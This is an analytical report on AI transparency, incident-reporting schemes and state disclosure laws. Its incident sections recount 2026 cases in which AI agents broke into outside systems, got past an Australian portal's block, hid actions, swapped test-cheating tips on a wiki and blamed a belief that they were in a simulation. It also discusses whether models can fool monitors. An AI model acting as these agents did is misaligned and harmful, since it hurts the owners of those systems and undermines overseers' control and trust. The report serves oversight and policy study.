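Most questions in the OECD framework are about a company's practices, such as how it classifies risks, how it tests a system before moving it beyond development, whether it uses outside experts, and whether it shares information about incidents. The OECD publishes the answers on a website but does not verify them, and a company faces no penalty for leaving a question blank or not taking part.

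Larkspur, the invented company, could complete this form truthfully without revealing that its model had broken into another firm's server. It could answer the question about sharing incident information by saying that it notifies affected parties and works with an industry association. It could answer the question about safeguards by describing its filter and the staff who test it. The questions cover a company's usual practices, so Larkspur would not have to report one serious exception. The original Responsible Care codes also focused on practices over results.

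The OECD published the first round of reports, from twenty organizations, in April 2025. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and seven Japanese companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The large Japanese share is unsurprising because Japan had started the process. A preparatory school in South Korea also filed a report. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did not submit reports.

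The website lists the companies that reported but doesn't identify those that didn't. To show who was missing, the OECD would need a list of developers that ought to report, and a voluntary scheme has no obvious way to produce one. New York addresses this problem by legally requiring large developers to register with the state. The Transparency Index addressed it differently, by scoring xAI without the company's cooperation.

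In September 2025 the OECD published *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It found that organizations used a wide range of methods to assess risks, including attacks on their own systems and tests run by other AI tools. Large technology companies had more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI-generated content were uncommon outside some large firms.

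The last finding is probably the most reliable, because companies have little reason to deny having a tool they have. The finding about large companies is harder to interpret, because a company with a policy department can write a fuller answer than a small firm even if their engineers do the same things. The answers also come only from companies that volunteered, so the results can't be extended to the whole industry.

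### What a common format adds

When companies fill in the same form, a reader can compare how five of them test for a given danger without searching five websites. Evasive answers are also easier to spot, because the reader can see one company's "None" next to a competitor's list of three known biases. Companies may find useful practices in one another's answers, and researchers can compare this year's entry with last year's if the registry keeps old versions.

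For hospitals, the format mainly saves time. CHAI's case study found that cards covered much of the descriptive information buyers wanted, but that they also needed information on continuous monitoring, incident response, vendor oversight and data handling. CHAI can add fields for these, but it would still rely on vendors to fill them in candidly.

A common format can also make figures look more comparable than they are. Suppose a program detects 99% of large bleeds and 80% of small ones. It will detect about 96% of all bleeds on a test set in which 85% are large, but 89.5% on a set with equal numbers of each. Two vendors with equally accurate products could enter these figures in the same field, and one product would look worse only because it was tested on different scans. A form can't correct for this, but hospitals could by running competing products on the same set of scans, ideally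 from their own patients.

CHAI has long planned for independent testing. Its card can record whether an outside party has validated the product, and it proposed a network of "assurance labs" to do the validation. In October 2024 it had 32 candidate labs and expected two to be running by the end of the year, but Fierce Healthcare found early in 2025 that CHAI had given no public update since. By then, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and his co-author Keith Woeltje had compared the feasibility of a national network to that of building a sandcastle during a hurricane.

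Such evidence is still needed. In a December 2026 interview, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, argued that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that its tools work. He also discussed state-run "sandboxes", supervised settings for testing healthcare AI.

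## Incident reporting and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Registry entries and questionnaires describe a company's products and usual practices, so they can easily omit a one-time event. Incident reports are meant to capture such events. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) entered the systems of several companies and at least one government while their developers were training or testing them. The largest AI companies already had a private channel for exchanging safety information, and in August another group of technology companies proposed a new one.

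### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement its members signed in March 2025 covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses such as jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards). Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking and autonomous action.

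This list covers only part of a break-in. A developer whose model had entered another company's network could tell the other members about the hacking ability the model had shown, and they could use that to tighten their own tests. But the facts outsiders would probably want most are who owned the network, what data the model took and how long it took to warn the owner, and none of these is a vulnerability, threat or capability.

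The information goes to member firms. The Forum's mandate also mentions government and civil society, but the public sees only the categories and occasional progress updates on the exchange. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed incidents in 2026 and all belong to the Forum, so they could have warned one another privately through it, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

### A proposed exchange with deadlines

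The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would deal with incidents directly. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) on 4 August as a draft for comment. The draft names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat.

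Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists what members would report: an AI system that enters or exploits an outside system without permission, one that breaches confidential information, and one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the system lacks permission. Members would also report some near misses and keep the evidence. A company would still have to report an incident even if it said its model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic had given that explanation for its own incidents five days earlier, but had reported them anyway.

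The draft sets these deadlines:

- affected organizations hear as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data;
- SAFE receives a confidential report within four business days;
- the public gets a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "when appropriate";
- members provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The public report is the weakest of these. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its publication is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could cite at least one of these after almost any break-in.

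SAFE would have little power over a member that missed a deadline. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning, not blame or enforcement, and its announcement mentions no penalty. The draft also lacks a safe harbor rule to protect companies from legal action over what they report, so a candid report might help a victim's lawyers. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but in August OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to report, did not belong to the alliance and had not agreed to report anything.

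### Reports from outsiders

Both channels depend on a company reporting its own failures. FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, takes reports from anyone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people who find a flaw often don't know where to send it, and that developers, security agencies and incident databases all use different forms. A flaw in one model often exists in others too, so a conscientious researcher might spend a day or more filling in a dozen forms.

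FLARE-AI users enter six pieces of information, with up to 30 fields available for more detail, and the tool prepares one report for all the developers, agencies and databases that should receive it. The team developed it with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic and Google. At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organizations.

A tool like FLARE-AI could have helped the volunteers who ran DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using the site to swap tips on cheating in their tests, and moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. With such a tool, the moderators could have sent one report to both OpenAI and a public incident database. But neither recipient would have had to act on it, and FLARE-AI can't help if nobody outside the company notices a problem.

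### Who made the incidents public

The table covers the main incidents, including some that involved misuse of a website and no break-in. All dates are in 2026.

| Event | Developer's discovery | Who made it public | How long after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: an early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | August | Anthropic, 9 September | About 8 months |
| From April: three other Claude models enter the systems of three organizations | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
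| Spring: OpenAI agents take over pages on DseWiki | Unclear | Reuters, early September | 2 to 3 months after moderators began deleting pages |
| 18 June: an OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 14 weeks |
| 10–12 July: OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 19–20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted involvement on 21 July | 6 days; 11 days |
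| 25–28 July: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unsanctioned actions in British government tests | Not a developer's test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | 1 week |
| Summer: OpenAI agents use US government sites in unintended ways | During a review begun after the Hugging Face break-in | The New York Times and OpenAI, 25 September | Unclear |
| Undated: a Meta containment failure | Unclear | Meta, by September | Months |
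| Undated: a Google containment failure | Unclear | Google, by September | Unclear |

The last two rows contain little detail. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that Meta and Google confirmed containment failures but doesn't date the events. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds only that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported their incidents months after they happened.

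Anthropic's cases are the best evidence for voluntary disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In the worst, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. The public would probably never have heard about these incidents if the company had kept quiet.

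But the search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside review can evidently improve a company's disclosure before the reviewers have read anything.

OpenAI's record is less flattering. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July and its admission to 21 July, which is quick. In several later cases, however, others disclosed the incident before OpenAI did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki episode only after Reuters had published it. According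 to the same article, unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. This reasoning has some merit, since anyone can edit a wiki, and The Express Tribune (2026) described similar activity on more than ten other websites as closer to spam than to hacking. But two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI's definition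 of an incident therefore determined what both Congress and the public could learn.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got past the block and reached public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and that the agent had also written files to an internal server.

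OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened and at least ten days after the company learned of it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it 13 days later, and the government was investigating in the meantime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint about the company's delay and his promise to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

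The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side found evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Publicity still led the government to set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related incidents, and led the minister for government services to ask officials to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform.

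The incidents involving OpenAI and US agencies were less serious still. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that agents accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau, and that OpenAI found no sign of a compromise at the commission. An attempt to hack the Education Department's civil rights office failed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was prioritizing the most serious ones.

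### Would deadlines have helped?

SAFE's timetable would have changed little at Anthropic. The company found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July, notified the affected organizations on Monday and published on Thursday, the fourth business day, when only a confidential report would have been due under SAFE. The draft's requirement to give notice as soon as possible would have put more pressure on OpenAI over the Medicare portal.

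In Anthropic's cases, though, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. The January break-in went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that delay, and it gives companies a slight incentive not to look. As with the untested firms in Dye's model, a developer that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully say it has no incidents to report.

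An exchange with deadlines would also need to define when a company "discovers" something, which is hard to do. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. OpenAI took about eight weeks to disclose what led to the Hugging Face break-in if the clock starts when any employee sees a warning sign, but only a day or two if it starts when the responsible managers understand what happened.

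In September OpenAI adopted its own disclosure timetable in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Employees can flag unexpected behaviour, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets: six business days for cases ready to disclose, 12 for those needing a little more investigation, and no fixed time for complex cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex. The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. A company could first disclose that a break-in happened and explain it later, since complex cases take longer to understand.

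An early explanation of an incident may well be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. This is a reason for caution in explaining incidents but apparently not for delay in reporting them, since the basic facts of the July account held up.

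Outside investigators can test such explanations if the company gives them enough access. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to roughly one week of events and a few days in its offices. Their review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Anthropic also decided the terms for the review of its own incidents, but it gave METR better ones, with an initial eight weeks, records from outside the incident period, and employees free to share confidential information.

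### Activity before the first disclosures

Transluce, an independent research lab, found signs of this behaviour in public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans websites. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarizes the analysis. Between 25 May and 21 June, agents on ordinary research tasks tried three times to exploit data providers' websites after normal requests had failed. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI and found the same pattern as early as 6 March.

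That date is four and a half months before OpenAI's first disclosure and before any break-in that companies had disclosed by the end of July. Anthropic's September disclosure put the first confirmed break-in earlier still, in January. One of the reports OpenAI published with its framework describes an incident from October 2025, in which a model uploaded a file to a hosting site so that it could cite the file. The upload was unauthorized but was not a break-in.

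The March evidence shows attempted break-ins but no successful ones, and Lemieux and Abouzeid do not say in their summary whose agents were responsible. Outside researchers can see that something automated is probing a website, but usually only the developer's records can show which model did it. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice Department and several state governments that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

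Nobody outside the companies can estimate how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned against reading its reports as evidence of frequency, and Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them presumably trivial. The British tests are unusual in giving the total number of runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid report unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates can't be compared, because the British institute had deliberately given the models internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour. A count of incidents is of little use unless the company also discloses how many runs it searched and what it was looking for.

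### California's definition

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm results from a catastrophic risk, broadly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property;
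3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California about the Medicare break-in, in which its agent entered an Australian government server without permission. Nobody touched OpenAI's model weights, which rules out the first kind of incident. The agent reached statistics and file names, so the harm was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, since it took actions the company did not intend, but nobody died or was injured. The agent got round some controls, but they belonged to the Australian government, and the published accounts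 don't suggest that it deceived OpenAI.

The same reasoning excludes three of the four kinds of incident in the table, because they depend on very serious harm or physical injury and the break-ins mainly affected data. The Hugging Face case comes closest to qualifying, because the agents got past OpenAI's own controls and *The Korea Times* reports an attempt to hide what they had done. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the episode would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

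Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. OpenAI did send a report about the wiki to European officials, who would not say when they received it. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public, and that the wiki episode does not fit cleanly into any of the European categories. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

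### Confidentiality and the aviation comparison

Companies will probably report more, and more frankly, if the reports stay private. SAFE's supporters point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA's system is a respectable precedent, but the Linux Foundation offers no evidence of how much of that system's success comes from confidentiality.

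The American aviation system has several features that SAFE lacks. NASA removes identifying details from reports and publishes many of them in a public, searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report. SAFE asks companies to be similarly candid but offers them no legal protection.

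Aviation also doesn't keep accidents confidential. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board investigates and publishes its findings. A model that tries to leave its test environment and fails is like a near miss. A model that enters Hugging Face's servers is more like an accident, because it has affected someone outside the company. Copying aviation's system would require both confidential reporting and public accident investigations, but the AI industry has so far proposed mainly confidential reporting.

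NASA also takes reports from individuals, and it neither employs nor regulates them. Under OpenAI's framework, employees report their concerns to OpenAI. If the employees' accounts to Reuters are accurate, the people who knew about the wiki could report it only to their own managers or a journalist.

Some evidence suggests that publicity also helps the industry learn. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, and says it did so in response. It had been running tests with accidental internet access since at least January, and no private exchange had prompted it to check. OpenAI admittedly had little to share about Hugging Face before 20 July, when it worked out what its agents had done. But DseWiki's moderators and the Australian government would have had no reason to look for similar activity if OpenAI had told only the Forum. After the announcement,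 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation.

Publicity also has drawbacks. It can identify a victim whose systems are still weak, and it hurts the companies that search hardest. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs led to bad headlines that a competitor that searched less avoided. To protect the victims, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts and the names of the affected organizations. It still published the number of incidents, the models involved and an account of each incident within six days of finding them.

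## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to publish some of what they used to publish by choice. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to switch models off. SB 53 requires neither, but it does require each large company to publish its own safety plan and follow it.

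### Who SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in the AI law archive AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

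SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, which avoids one common fault of compute-based rules. Its threshold can still miss models that matter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models were thought to exceed it in October 2025. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

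The threshold may now also miss some of the best models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so Anthropic may have published several of its long system cards without being legally required to. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to disclose their training compute. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

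### A safety plan that binds the company

A large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability could become catastrophic, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it reaches the casualty or damage threshold in the law's incident rules and the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

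The law lists the subjects but lets each company decide what to promise about them. A developer could set its biological weapons threshold well above its competitors' and still comply.

A company must now keep whatever promises it makes in its framework, though. In 2025, a company that ignored its framework risked bad press and perhaps a deception case. Since January 2026, it has also risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. A company first counts as large at $500 million in revenue, so the publicity of a court case would probably hurt it more than a single maximum fine.

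*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is also uncertain what a court would treat as a violation. The penalty gives lawyers another reason to prefer "may consider" to a firm promise. A company can also weaken a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 separately bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their framework. These bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Unlike consumer and securities law, they don't depend on what customers or investors would care about, so they fit safety claims much better.

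### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Disclosure | Who must make it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk tests and their results | Large frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
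| Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

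The basic facts include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which companies would publish anyway to attract customers. The risk summaries are more useful because they must include the results of the company's own assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. Companies can publish these summaries in a system card, so a late or missing report like those of 2025 could now lead to a fine if the model is above the threshold.

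California exempts reports on incidents and internal use from its public-records law. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason for confidentiality while a weakness remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date, so a report stays confidential even after the company has fixed the problem.

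From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries on internal use, so the public may never get even an anonymized account of them.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the emergency office, but reviewing their reports is optional, while reviewing developers' reports is mandatory. The moderators of DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, could have filed a report without ever learning whether anyone had read it.

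Employees may also disclose safety information, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If a worker shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

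These rules protect a fairly small group. Late amendments removed protections for contractors, according to the Assembly's analysis. The new protections also don't cover talking to a journalist, which is how the public learned about the wiki.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with a misleading 98% filter score, operates in California and earns $800 million a year. It would now have to publish a framework, summarize its biology and hacking tests, and say how far its outside testers were involved. It would not have to disclose that it could edit their findings. Larkspur could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the 98% figure, unless it had published the number reasonably and in good faith. Its card could still leave out the training data and the model's break-in at another firm. Larkspur would have to report the break-in to the state only if it met the law's narrow definition of an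 incident.

### The redaction rule

A developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the nature of any redactions and justify them, as far as the concerns behind them allow. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

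Disclosing redactions is better than silence because readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, and the five-year rule preserves the original for an investigator. But the company first decides which redactions are necessary, and it doesn't have to send the unredacted text to anyone. The emergency office has no stated duty to check redactions, so in practice the attorney general would have to suspect a problem and demand the original.

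A company may also have little need to redact, because the law asks for summaries of risk assessments, and summaries leave most things out. A company that blacks out a paragraph about a failed biology test must explain why, but it has no redaction to explain if it writes a shorter summary that doesn't mention the test. That omission might still break the rule against misleading statements. A count of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of how much companies had withheld, and there seems to be no published count for the law's first year.

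### Models used inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, an April 2026 proposal, tries to fill that gap. It covers any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research, safety testing or running its core systems, including models that it has also released. The proposal suggests questions under four headings:

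- **Capabilities:** Is the model related to one that the public can use? What share of the company's internal computing goes to internal models?
- **Usage:** What tasks does the model do? Does it usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of its changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors?
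- **Governance:** Who has access, and which uses does the company forbid?

A developer answering these questions would report facts, whereas in a risk assessment it reports its own conclusion. If a developer told the state that the risk from internal use is low, an official would have little basis for disagreeing. If the developer also had to report that its models worked unsupervised for days and that humans reviewed 5% of their changes, the official could at least ask how it had reached that conclusion.

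Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal models could reveal a company's strategy and might push its competitors to speed up their own automated research. Under the proposal, companies would therefore publish rough summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They could report facts about a model's origins to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

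The proposal concedes that nothing can fully remove the risk to a company's reputation, but argues that developers benefit from finding bad practices early. They do, but a private review would give them the same benefit, so this is a weak reason to disclose. An example in the proposal is a better argument. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have included in a summary before he found them.

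California's law enacts part of the private half of this proposal, but without the list of questions. The proposal would have companies report test scores at least every 90 days, and sooner after a major update to an internal model. The law's default is every three months, but a company can choose another reasonable schedule.

### The first year in California

Companies published frameworks and reports in 2026, but their explanations of changes did not obviously improve. Zhu compared three framework revisions completed before the law took effect with five completed afterwards, which are too few to measure the law's effect. By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in the earlier revisions and 67% in the later ones. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened, removed or relocated them before the law, and 72% did so after.

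xAI's revision of June 2026 looks more like a compliance problem. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published account of the revision. Carnegie Endowment had listed xAI among the developers above the compute threshold. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the statute doesn't define a "material modification". Still, if xAI published no justification within 30 days, it is hard to see how a revision of that size complied.

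Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording closely follows SB 53, alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. When Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy, it also moved its commitments on security audits into the framework without saying so in its account of the revision. Splitting commitments between two documents could let a company argue that only one of them is legally binding.

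The first public accusation that a company had violated California's law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, to guard against behaviour like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

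OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

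The dispute depends on whether OpenAI explained its rule or changed it. An explanation would be fine, but a change would need a revised framework and a published justification, and even then might have come too late for this model. The good-faith exception wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and does not appear to have announced a decision since. If the office accepted OpenAI's reading, other companies might conclude that ambiguous wording is safer than clear wording.

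OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had already reported critics' objection that companies would have to report hacking only if somebody suffered physical harm. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

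Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, but does not name SB 53 as the legal basis. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can obtain internal messages and logs that SB 53 would never have revealed. But the investigation began because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already publicly disclosed the attack. By early December, California did not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

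OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the period when the Hugging Face attack happened. The quoted passage does not mention reporting what the monitoring finds.

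### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines large developers by revenue, whereas the earlier text used computing power.

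Large developers must also register with New York, whereas California has no list of the companies that should report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. This power may be the most important difference, because if companies start sending one-paragraph summaries, the office may be able to require more without waiting for the legislature.

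Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would not have helped with the break-ins of 2026, because companies would not have had to report them in either state. The definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* match California's on loss of control and deception.

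Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and addresses the lack of outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have suitable experience, get access to all necessary materials, and respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

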